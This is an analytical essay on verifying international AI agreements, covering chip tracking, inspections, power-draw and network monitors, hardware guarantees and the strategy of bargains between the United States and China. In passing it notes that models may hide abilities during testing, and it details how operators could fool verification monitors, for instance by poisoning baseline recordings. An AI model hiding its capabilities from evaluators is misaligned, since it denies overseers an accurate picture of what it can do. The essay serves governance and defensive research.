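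A watermark would help identify the AI systems of a state that obeyed the rules, but it would do much less to catch a state that broke them, because that state could leave it off. Missile silos were more reliable evidence because states had their own reason to build them, which was to protect the missiles from attack. Separate hardware for military AI might be similarly reliable if armies wanted it for security anyway.

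The evidence for putting AI in the dead zone is also less direct than it looks. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their 24 technologies, along with anything that only improves other weapons, and their later chapter describes AI as that kind of enabling technology. They think most of the excluded technologies would also have been hard to control, but states had little reason to limit those, whereas they may have a strong reason to limit AI.

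More importantly, a limit doesn't have to separate military from civil uses. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made secret tank production much easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have done enormous damage to their economies. MIRI's draft takes the same approach to AI, since its caps on training apply to everyone. Inspectors would only need to check whether a large run exceeded the cap and, if so, had an exemption, not whether it was for an army or a hospital. This would make inspection simpler but would harm the civil economy.

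Chips are therefore in the dead zone if the parties want to limit only military chips, but closer to warships if they count all powerful AI chips and restrict what inspectors see. A cap on all large training runs is closer to the nuclear case. Inspectors would still have to tell training from other computing, but only a few companies train models at that scale, and they could separate this training from their other work. Deployed models remain in the dead zone because millions of people use them and the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes.

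### Does the supply chain make AI easier to watch?

Vaynman and Volpe also claim that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. Their evidence is that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek built competitive models despite American restrictions on chip exports. But the industry depends on one Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, ASML, and one Taiwanese chipmaker, TSMC, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, says in an interview for the Carnegie Council that rules on AI take effect through chips, data centres and cables, because these determine who gets access to AI.

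DeepSeek's success shows that withholding chips did not stop China from building good models, but not that the chips were impossible to count. The company trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 processors from Nvidia, an American firm that could have recorded their sale. A count that began after the sale might well have missed them, because 2,048 processors are few enough to hide in an ordinary data centre.

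The concentrated supply chain is therefore a good reason to think that states could track new chips, and a good reason to start soon. It helps less with chips already sold, and it will help less with future ones if China builds its own advanced chip industry. Scharre adds that private companies now develop AI and armed forces have to get it from them. This makes large training runs easier to watch than critics expect, since most take place at commercial sites rather than military bases. It also makes military use harder to identify, because an army may use the same model as everyone else.

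The table compares what a rival could observe in each case, using the technology available in late 2026.

| What a rival needs to know | Nuclear arsenals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stock | Good for deployed missiles and bombers, poor for stored warheads | Good for new chips if factories cooperate, poor for chips already sold |
| Where production happens | A few large nuclear plants | A few chip factories; large data centres are visible, small ones are not |
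| Smallest amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Compute for a given capability, falling about sixfold a year |
| Whether a civil site has changed its use | Missing material gives inspectors a clue | Nothing goes missing |
| Whether the owner has destroyed a weapon or model | Inspectors can watch a missile's destruction | Hidden copies may remain |
| Technical know-how | Invisible, but useless without fissile material | Invisible, and reduces the compute needed |
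| Capability | Test explosions are detectable abroad unless very small | Tests need the developer's cooperation, and models may hide abilities |
| What inspections give away | Mostly nuclear secrets | Little for chips, more for training runs, most for deployed models |

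## Verifying an agreement on AI

A rival can count new AI chips and see large data centres, but neither shows that a state is keeping an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to establish two claims: that the computing a state has declared complies with the rules, and that the state has no undeclared computing. The first claim fails if a declaration is false, or if it is true but reveals a breach that nobody notices. The second fails if undeclared work runs at a declared data centre or a hidden one. A state that means to cheat will choose the method inspectors are worst at detecting, so the weakest check limits the reliability of the whole system.

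Baker and colleagues consider only workloads that occupy thousands of chips for months. Verifying MIRI's draft treaty would be much harder, because inspectors would have to account for any set of more than 16 H100s.

### Declarations and site visits

A state would begin by declaring who owns its AI chips, where they are and what they do. Inspectors would then visit some of the sites, count the chips and compare them with the declaration. They could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

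Suppose a state has declared 200 data centres and is cheating at one of them, and inspectors visit 20 at random each quarter. They have a 10 per cent chance of picking the cheating site in any quarter, and a chance of 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent, over a year. If they fail to recognise the cheating on half of their visits to that site, their chance of detecting it over a year is about 19 per cent. If the state cheats at five sites, the chance that inspectors pick at least one rises to about 41 per cent a quarter. But even visiting all 200 declared sites every week would give them no chance of finding an undeclared one.

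Inspection visits could start soon because they need people more than new technology. But a chip looks the same whatever it is doing, and an operator can stop a forbidden run before the inspectors arrive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add a cruder fallback for when inspectors can't tell what a facility is doing, which is to have its power cut and check that it stays off. This would work, but IFP worries that, without better methods, an agreement to pace AI development would in practice mean pausing it.

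### Recording what the chips do

Inspectors could learn how chips are used between visits by measuring the current they draw. A chip draws current in different patterns when it trains a model, answers users or sits idle. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip, recorded the patterns of permitted work, and fitted a monitor that flagged anything unlike them. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training that he then hid among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds.

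The method's main advantage is that inspectors don't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. Kimpson contrasts it with the work of Rahman and Tajdari, who built a classifier to recognise training from readings that the chips report about themselves. Their classifier was 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions but detected only 43 per cent of training under one disguise that was new to it.

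The recordings of permitted work are the weak point, because inspectors have to make them on the operator's machines. An operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can make the monitor classify training as normal. In Kimpson's test, adding ninety seconds of training to about half an hour of recordings made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. The monitor still raised no false alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

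The test also used a model about four thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-R1. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large run should set off many at once, but an operator might then spread the work thinly.

Another option is to record what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that would compute a "hash" of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal them. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Months later, the inspectors can pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. They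 need to check only a sample. If an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time.

The gateway would also rewrite the timing and spare fields of each message, where an operator could hide information. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would let the operator see everything the inspectors receive. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have so far published only a design. The gateway covers only the data centre's links to the outside, so it could keep the results of a forbidden run from leaving over the wires but would not stop the run itself. Physically smuggling out a model's weights would be hard, but an engineer might be able to memorise a better training method or write it down in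 a few pages.

Taps between the chips would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Inspectors would have to work from samples, and reconstructing a cluster's activity from samples is still unsolved.

Inspectors also need to know whether the developer's logs are accurate. The developer could hand over its training code, its data and copies of the model saved during training, and the inspectors could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on their own computers. If training from one saved copy produces roughly the next, the log is probably genuine. The match is only rough because AI chips don't always give identical results. A forger can exploit that tolerance, and might even invent a training history that passes the test but never happened. Baker and colleagues suggest further checks against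 this, though they can't say which would be enough.

Repeating logged work can't expose a run that the operator left out of the log. To detect one, inspectors would use the known number of chips at the site to check whether the declared work and idle time account for all the computing those chips could have done. If a declared job took twice as long as it should have, the operator may have been running something else. Measurements from outside the chips are imprecise, however, so a small share of the computing could still go undetected.

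### Checks built into the hardware

Chips could also keep the logs themselves. Many can already refuse to start with unapproved software, and some offer "confidential computing", which lets people run agreed programs on data that even the machine's owner can't read. A chip with these features could sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. No external sensor could be as precise. But governments would have chips owned or designed by their rivals in their own buildings, and would have plenty of time to attack the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

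Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are a more ambitious version. Each AI chip would sit in a secure enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", which could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Tampering with the enclosure would disable the device.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rivals could trust the same device. They could design it together, with each side justifying every choice, or each could make its own guarantee processor, with everything passing through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock, so neither side could change the rules alone.

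Inspectors would also have to make sure that factories built the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one in every thousand finished devices. If somebody had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance falls to under 10 per cent for 100 altered devices and to 0.1 per cent for a single device. Large-scale secret training would require many altered devices, but one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Sampling therefore protects much better against secret training than against model theft.

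Unlike sensors and visits, hardware that locks itself also works on chips that inspectors can't find. A hidden cluster would stop working once its licence ran out. But whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that each state could license its own chips while inspectors watched, so that the inspectors would learn of every licence but could not refuse one.

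*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years, partly because the new chips would have to replace a large share of the old ones.

### Testing models without handing them over

Some rules would require inspectors to examine a model that its developer needs to keep secret. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. The developer would send in the model and the inspectors would send in their tests, but neither would see what the other had sent. The hashes from the gateway would show that the tested model was the one in use, and only the test results would leave the building.

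Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides might divide responsibility for security. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so that the developer couldn't rig them. The developer's government would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and unauthorised cables, and search people for storage devices as they left. A simple pass or fail reveals almost nothing, but it doesn't help inspectors investigate an odd result. Each further answer reveals a little more. If both sides trusted it, an AI inspector might reduce this problem, because its operators could wipe its memory afterwards.

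The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a simpler approach with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using confidential computing to run safety tests on existing chips, but the pilot did not have to be secure against two hostile governments.

Sensors and network taps could also leak secrets through a hidden transmitter, or contain a means of sabotage. Both sides would want to approve one simple design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and keep all of them off the internet.

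### Finding what nobody declared

All of these methods except locked chips require inspectors to know where the computing is. The most promising way to find out is to track the chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could therefore record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to keep new chips out of hidden sites today, and that in the worst case governments could halt production.

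Older chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain untraced. That would be enough for more than 60,000 of the 16-chip sets that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't establish its location. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an owner could fake a chip's reported location by tampering with the chip or with GPS signals; inspectors would therefore have to check a random sample in person.

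Satellites can find large data centres, and Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a program to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

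Electricity records can help identify data centres because they use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and many factories. Between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts. The search also needs the cooperation of the local utility, and it would miss a site with its own generator.

Deliberate concealment makes verification harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though hiding the larger one would be difficult. They used public research, so intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites.

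People can expose cheating at both declared and hidden sites, and developing an advanced model can involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Inspectors could ask staff a narrow set of agreed questions, and meet every staff member regularly in private so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. States could start these interviews with little preparation. Baker and colleagues can't say how well the interviews would work, because a cheating state would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. As AI takes over more of the research, that team could be even smaller.

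National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But third countries may find it hard to judge an accusation that depends on secret sources. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the verification if states want an agreement before the technical methods are ready.

### How layering changes the odds

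The table uses the earlier example of a state with 200 declared sites and adds other detection methods with invented success rates. Sensors and logs catch half of all cheating at declared sites each quarter. Whistleblowers and spies catch 10 per cent of cheating at any site. Chip tracking and satellites find 30 per cent of hidden sites. Each method works independently of the others.

| Methods in use | Cheating at a declared site, caught within six months | Within a year | Hidden site, found within six months | Within a year |
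|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random visits | 19% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Visits, sensors and logs | 80% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| The above, with whistleblowers and spies | 84% | 97% | 19% | 34% |
| The above, with chip tracking and satellites | 84% | 97% | 60% | 84% |

Sensors and logs greatly raise the chance of detecting cheating at declared sites but not at hidden ones, so a rational cheater would build a hidden site. Once sensors and logs are in place, the parties would gain more from looking for hidden sites than from further inspections of declared ones.

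Real methods would not be fully independent. One official who controlled both the logs and the staff rota could defeat several of them. The yearly figures for hidden sites are probably too high as well, because a site that escapes one satellite search is likely to escape the next for the same reason, whereas each random draw of declared sites is independent of the last. But tampering with sensors or chips takes people, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore think that a whistleblower programme would make the technical methods more reliable.

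States could not implement the whole table today. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute were largely unverifiable in 2025 but would become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after that effort. The effort had hardly begun a year later, when IFP found that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on verification technology, and that most of the promising methods had not reached a working prototype.

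### How much warning is enough?

Detecting a breach is useful only if there is still time to respond. MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If American leaders wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching a breach within that time through random visits alone, inspectors would have to visit about 137 of the 200 sites every quarter. Even then, governments would need some of the six months to confirm the breach, agree on a response and perhaps restart their own projects.

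A limit set well below the dangerous level gives the parties more time to find a violation before it becomes dangerous. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations in about three days, and inspectors would have little chance of finding it in that time. The same site would need more than nine months to reach 10^26, so if only a run of that size were dangerous, inspectors would have that long to find the site.

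Verification must make cheating too risky to be worthwhile and reveal a serious breach early enough for the other parties to respond, but it need not provide certainty, which no method can. In the numerical example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a 44 per cent chance of detection was enough to deter a cheat who had little hope of quick success. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and then demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect machines.

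This tolerance has limits. Exceeding a training cap by a few per cent probably changes little, but a single stolen copy of a dangerous model could do great harm, and discovering the theft would not bring the copy back. The parties therefore need strong security for such models as well as good inspections.

### The sceptics' case

Even if inspectors could cope with today's largest projects, sceptics can doubt that this will last. As algorithms improve, inspectors will have to find smaller projects, while the smallest site that a satellite can pick out stays the same size. At the sixfold annual rate, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 10,000 in about fifteen months and 1,000 in a little over two and a half years. A hidden site that now needs 290 days to match a run of 10^26 operations would need 48 days in one year's time and eight days in two years' time. Chip tracking could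 stop the hidden stock from growing, but the chips already in it would become more useful every year.

Lowering the treaty's limits to keep pace makes the search even harder, because inspectors then have to find smaller sites. The smallest sites that satellites can reliably find are more than 600 times larger than MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, so enforcing that limit would depend from the first day on chip records, informers and spies.

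Sceptics also worry about training scattered across many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that it will become almost as efficient as training in one place. They still think verification could work, provided that it covers small data centres as well as large ones. That would be an enormous job. If inspectors visited 20 of 20,000 sites each quarter, any particular site would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being inspected that quarter. Millions of people also own graphics cards, and the best consumer models are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

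Baker and colleagues concede that training spread across thousands of consumer devices would defeat the technical methods. They reply that such training would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might inform on the rest. This answer is reasonable for now, but it will weaken if AI agents can organise the work themselves.

The sceptics are right that these methods could not enforce a permanent ban on a given capability, and Baker and colleagues agree. They see verification as a way for governments to understand the most advanced systems and prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. This requires only a few years of reliable monitoring of the largest projects, which is much more realistic. Restricting research into more efficient training could extend the period, though Koopmanschap and Barten leave open by how much.

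## Making promises credible when a few states hold most of the capability

Inspectors can tell a government what its rival is doing this year, but not what the rival will do in five years, when it may be much stronger and no longer need the agreement. This limit matters more when the parties are more unequal or expect to become so, and in AI they are already very unequal.

### Who has the chips and the models

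According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China (including Chinese-made chips) and 18 per cent to all other countries combined. The gap is widening. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. Three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres are Chinese, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

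Training is even more concentrated in the two countries. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Germany, Japan and France once led in supercomputing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal shares of large AI clusters, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

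The American lead in models is smaller than the lead in chips. MIRI's draft treaty put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a developer with a seventh of the compute could match today's best model in about thirteen months. American chips also help Chinese models spread, because cloud companies run those models in data centres full of American chips (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

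The Chinese figures are uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

Whether the gap lasts depends largely on American policy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in one year would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. The Council uses this to argue for keeping export controls. It also means the United States could deliberately narrow the gap as its part of a bargain, though it could hardly take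 the chips back if the bargain failed. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a much slower change, with China at about 15 per cent of world compute by 2031, Europe at 5 and other countries at 11, which would leave the United States with about 69 per cent.

### A bargain between two powers

Having most of the capability in a few states makes an agreement easier to reach. If each government needed for an agreement had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be 81 per cent with two governments and 35 per cent with ten. Inspectors would also have fewer countries to cover.

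The same agreement could be a form of domination for everybody else. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China each have a veto over changes to the limits. Other members would also have to obey the limits, but could not block an exemption the two powers agreed to give each other. In Deudney's terms, the two powers would be under mutual restraint while jointly heading a hierarchy over everyone else. Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University makes a similar complaint about the present, in an essay summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). Schools, hospitals and government offices worldwide are adopting AI, but people in a few places decide its safety standards and which languages it supports.

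Third countries would still be safer under this arrangement than in an unrestrained race, because a pandemic or an escaped AI system would harm them too. Two powers that distrust each other would also often block each other's worst ideas. But third countries don't control that rivalry, and they would lose this protection if Washington and Beijing became friends.

Some middle powers have considerable leverage because the supply of AI chips depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips within its borders. Inspectors would need to record new chips at the factory, so the countries with factories could ask for a say over the limits in return for admitting inspectors.

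A threat to stop supplying chips is harder to use. Taiwan relies on American protection, and a boycott would give both great powers a reason to build their own factories. It would also hurt the two powers unequally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States, though a boycott of AI chips alone would fall mainly on the United States, which gets most of them. The middle powers should therefore use this leverage early, and use it to gain lasting rights rather than a discount on chips, which would be worth little once the factories had competitors.

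Countries without chip factories can offer sites, electricity or money, and they can join a bloc. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A middle power that joined such a coalition would gain chips and protection but commit its leverage to one side, so before joining it should ask for some power to stop the coalition's leader.

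### Why a declining state may fight

War destroys part of whatever the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer. Many political scientists say that states sometimes fail to agree on one because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks this doesn't explain some wars well. In 1939 the British government was becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, and this made it more willing to fight. Powell's alternative explanation requires no mistake by either side. A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to be generous later, so its declining rival fights while it still has a good chance of winning.

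Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of five periods. They are equally strong now, but one is declining. A war lowers each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. If the declining state fights now, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 = 2.3.

If the declining state waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, 1. Suppose its chance of winning a war then falls to 0.1. By threatening to fight, it can secure only 0.1 × 4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from the remaining four periods. That makes 1.2 in all, so it fights now. The rising state could credibly offer a little more, because it also wants to avoid the cost of a war, but that would bring the total only to 1.6. It might promise 3, but both sides know it would gain by breaking that promise once it was strong.

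Now suppose that verified limits on AI keep the declining state's chance of winning at 0.4. Its threat then secures 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.4 from the later periods, for a total of 2.4. This is slightly more than it could expect from war, so it need not fight. The limits reduce what its rival can gain from dishonesty, even though they don't make the rival more honest. They also don't have to freeze the balance of power. In this example, the declining state would do better to fight now than to rely on its later threat only if its chance of winning were going to fall below 0.375.

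Powell's general result is that war follows when power shifts more in a single period than the two sides together gain by keeping the peace. Here that joint gain is 0.4. In the version that ends in war, the rising state's value of fighting goes from 2.3 to 3.4, a shift of 1.1. Because the result depends on the shift in each period, slowing a change can prevent a war even if power eventually shifts just as far. This is a strategic reason for pacing AI, separate from the need for time to make it safe.

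The example assumes that each side loses little by fighting. If each lost more than 1.5, the declining state would accept the first period's prize and nothing afterwards rather than fight. The losses from a nuclear war would surely be greater than that. The danger comes from attacks that seem likely to lead to smaller losses. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might hit data centres with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, believing it could contain the war that followed.

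Concessions can shift power too. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights, where the disputed land was a military asset. Closing a data centre or exporting a million chips is a concession of this kind. In one version of the model, states can make a series of small concessions without fighting, but a large one can cause a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a concession would have to change the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Parties to an AI agreement should therefore exchange chips and data centre closures in stages.

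Verification also helps by deterring states from military investments that would shift the balance of power. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a model of such investments, developed with Alexandre Debs. In the model, peace always prevails if rivals can see the investment perfectly, because the investing state knows that it would be attacked and so doesn't invest. The model fits a secret government project to build superintelligence better than it fits AI in general, since companies will go on improving AI for commercial reasons whatever their government intends. The peace also depends on a threat of preventive war, as it does under MAIM.

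### What a dominant state can do to reassure others

Limits may fail or come too late, leaving the United States with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest ask how it could then convince its adversaries that it would refrain from "trampling" (using AI to threaten their survival). They call a policy of not trampling "restraint", and recommend that the United States consider it in its own interest, because a preventive war against a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

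They identify two obstacles to making promises credible. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may grow more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

In the model of the type shift problem, an adversary attacks if the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive is greater than c/V, where c is the adversary's loss from a preventive war and V is its loss from being trampled. If being trampled is ten times as bad as a war, the adversary will tolerate a chance of up to 10 per cent. If the chance is 3 per cent each year, the cumulative chance passes 10 per cent in the fourth year.

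A government can try to prove its good intentions by accepting costs. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does good behaviour save it money or reputation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | No | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Yes | A public pledge |
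| Reducible | Now, with a refund for keeping its promise | Yes | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk costs can't separate a restrained government from an aggressive one. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 5, and dominance would be worth 20 to an aggressive American government. A restrained government would pay up to 5 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 25 because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore match any payment the restrained one would make, and the adversary would learn nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

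Tying hands can work because it reduces what the state gains by breaking its word. In the model, the penalty must be at least as large as the value of dominance, which is 20 in this example. Even an aggressive government would then keep its promise, so the adversary would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But a damaged reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since leading a friendly world is better than ruling a hostile one, but that it would probably be too small to keep an aggressive government to its promise.

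Reducible costs have to be just as large, but the penalty works even if nobody disapproves of the state's conduct, because the state loses something material. Patell and Guest consider them among the more promising signals, though governments have hardly any experience using them to show restraint.

For the near future, they suggest combining several weaker measures. Besides regular diplomacy, the government could arrange for the documents that specify how American AI models should behave to include respect for other countries' sovereignty, and could appoint officials known for restraint. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes and covert action, and a larger part in decisions to use force. Such laws would need to be worded with AI in mind. A 2014 bill would have covered combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, but a first strike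 run by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules about AI weapons could also backfire by convincing adversaries that the weapons would soon be ready.

### Removing the option to dominate

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that lacked the capabilities needed for trampling, or that would refuse to use them even if the government ordered it. An adversary who was sure of such a guarantee would need no other reassurance.

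A state with little AI capability would have good reasons to doubt a more capable state's guarantee about what its models would refuse to do. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and inspectors would have to rule out hidden models as well as examine the declared ones. AI could also contribute to ordinary research that led to a new weapon, which the armed forces could then use without any AI. A model that met the guarantee might help to build a successor that didn't. To prevent this, each generation would have to pass its restrictions on to the next, but goals that nobody can change are dangerous if they are badly chosen.

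Three other mechanisms, which rely on assets and weapons, are more speculative. The simplest is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States forfeits if it breaks its promise. Money is a poor choice, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Computer chips are better. American companies could keep many of them in a country over which Washington had little control and use them remotely for as long as the promise lasted. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would have to act quickly, because a country able to overpower its adversaries might also be able to retake its chips by force. Deciding how many chips would be enough is also hard.

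"Active shields" are weapons that can be used only in defence, an idea that Patell and Guest take from Eric Drexler's 1987 work. Such a weapon might fire only after detecting an attack. The United States would have an incentive to trigger it with a fake attack, and an adversary would have an incentive to hide a real one. Each side would also argue for detection rules that it secretly knew how to defeat. A geographical limit is simpler, because a missile that shuts down over a particular country only has to detect its own location. But shields would reassure nobody if the United States kept enough ordinary weapons to attack without them.

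Under automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger damage to American assets, such as a power cut at military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Under that deal, UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, a false alarm could be disastrous, and an adversary might try to cause one. The United States could also build new systems without the trigger.

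Patell and Guest acknowledge that the measures would probably not completely reassure adversaries who are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. They also think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the speculative mechanisms today, and far from obvious that it should. They are more hopeful about reassuring adversaries who are unsure. In the earlier example, an adversary that saw only a one-in-three chance of American dominance could tolerate a 30 per cent chance of aggression instead of 10 per cent. The promises might also need to last only until that adversary caught up.

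### Who could stop the leader?

Most of these measures are ways for the United States to bind itself, but republican security theory requires that somebody else be able to check its power. If a president decided to abandon restraint, nobody abroad could enforce a public pledge. Congress might object, but its members answer to American voters, who may not mind. Shields and automatic triggers don't depend on the president's goodwill, but the United States would still own them and could look for ways to disable them.

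Escrow is different because a foreign government would control the chips. Its value as a check depends on how many chips are held abroad. Suppose the United States has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and places about a third of it, 25 per cent of the world total, in other countries. If the hosts seized those chips after a breach and all the other countries worked together, they would have 53 per cent and the United States 47. If the hosts could only destroy the chips, the United States would still have 63 per cent of what was left. Hosts would therefore need their own engineers and software to use the chips they seized and make the check fully effective. Spreading the chips among several middle powers would make them harder to retake and would give those countries some of the influence they lack under a two-power agreement.

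Even this might not restrain a state that already had a decisive advantage. The republican answer is to prevent any state from gaining one.

### Proposals to preserve a balance

Aarne and Petrie call a promise not to use or develop AI in ways that threaten other states a "sovereignty guarantee". They contrast it with a "balance of power guarantee", which prevents any state from getting too far ahead. The parties could provide the second kind by limiting compute or capabilities, sharing the best models, giving one another vetoes, working on frontier AI together, or limiting their armed forces.

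A limit on total compute would be relatively easy to verify, but the parties would have to agree on the ratio between their shares. Freezing the present shares would leave China at a sevenfold disadvantage, while equal limits at China's level would require the United States to idle about six-sevenths of its chips. A ratio in between is possible, but the weaker side may come to resent it. In 1922 Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

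Even equal compute would not guarantee equal capability. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year in one country and four times as efficient in the other, the faster country would have 2.25 times as much effective compute after two years and about five times as much after four. Limits on tested capabilities would deal with this, but only if developers couldn't game the tests.

Sharing would address the gap directly by requiring the leader to give its rivals access to its best models, perhaps for a fee. The models would run on secure chips that kept the weights hidden but let rivals use the models in private, and the leader could not withdraw a model after sharing it. AI progress could continue, which makes sharing attractive to states that want the economic benefits. But every party would have the same dangerous capabilities, so sharing would do nothing to prevent accidents or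 loss of control, and a country with more chips could still run more copies.

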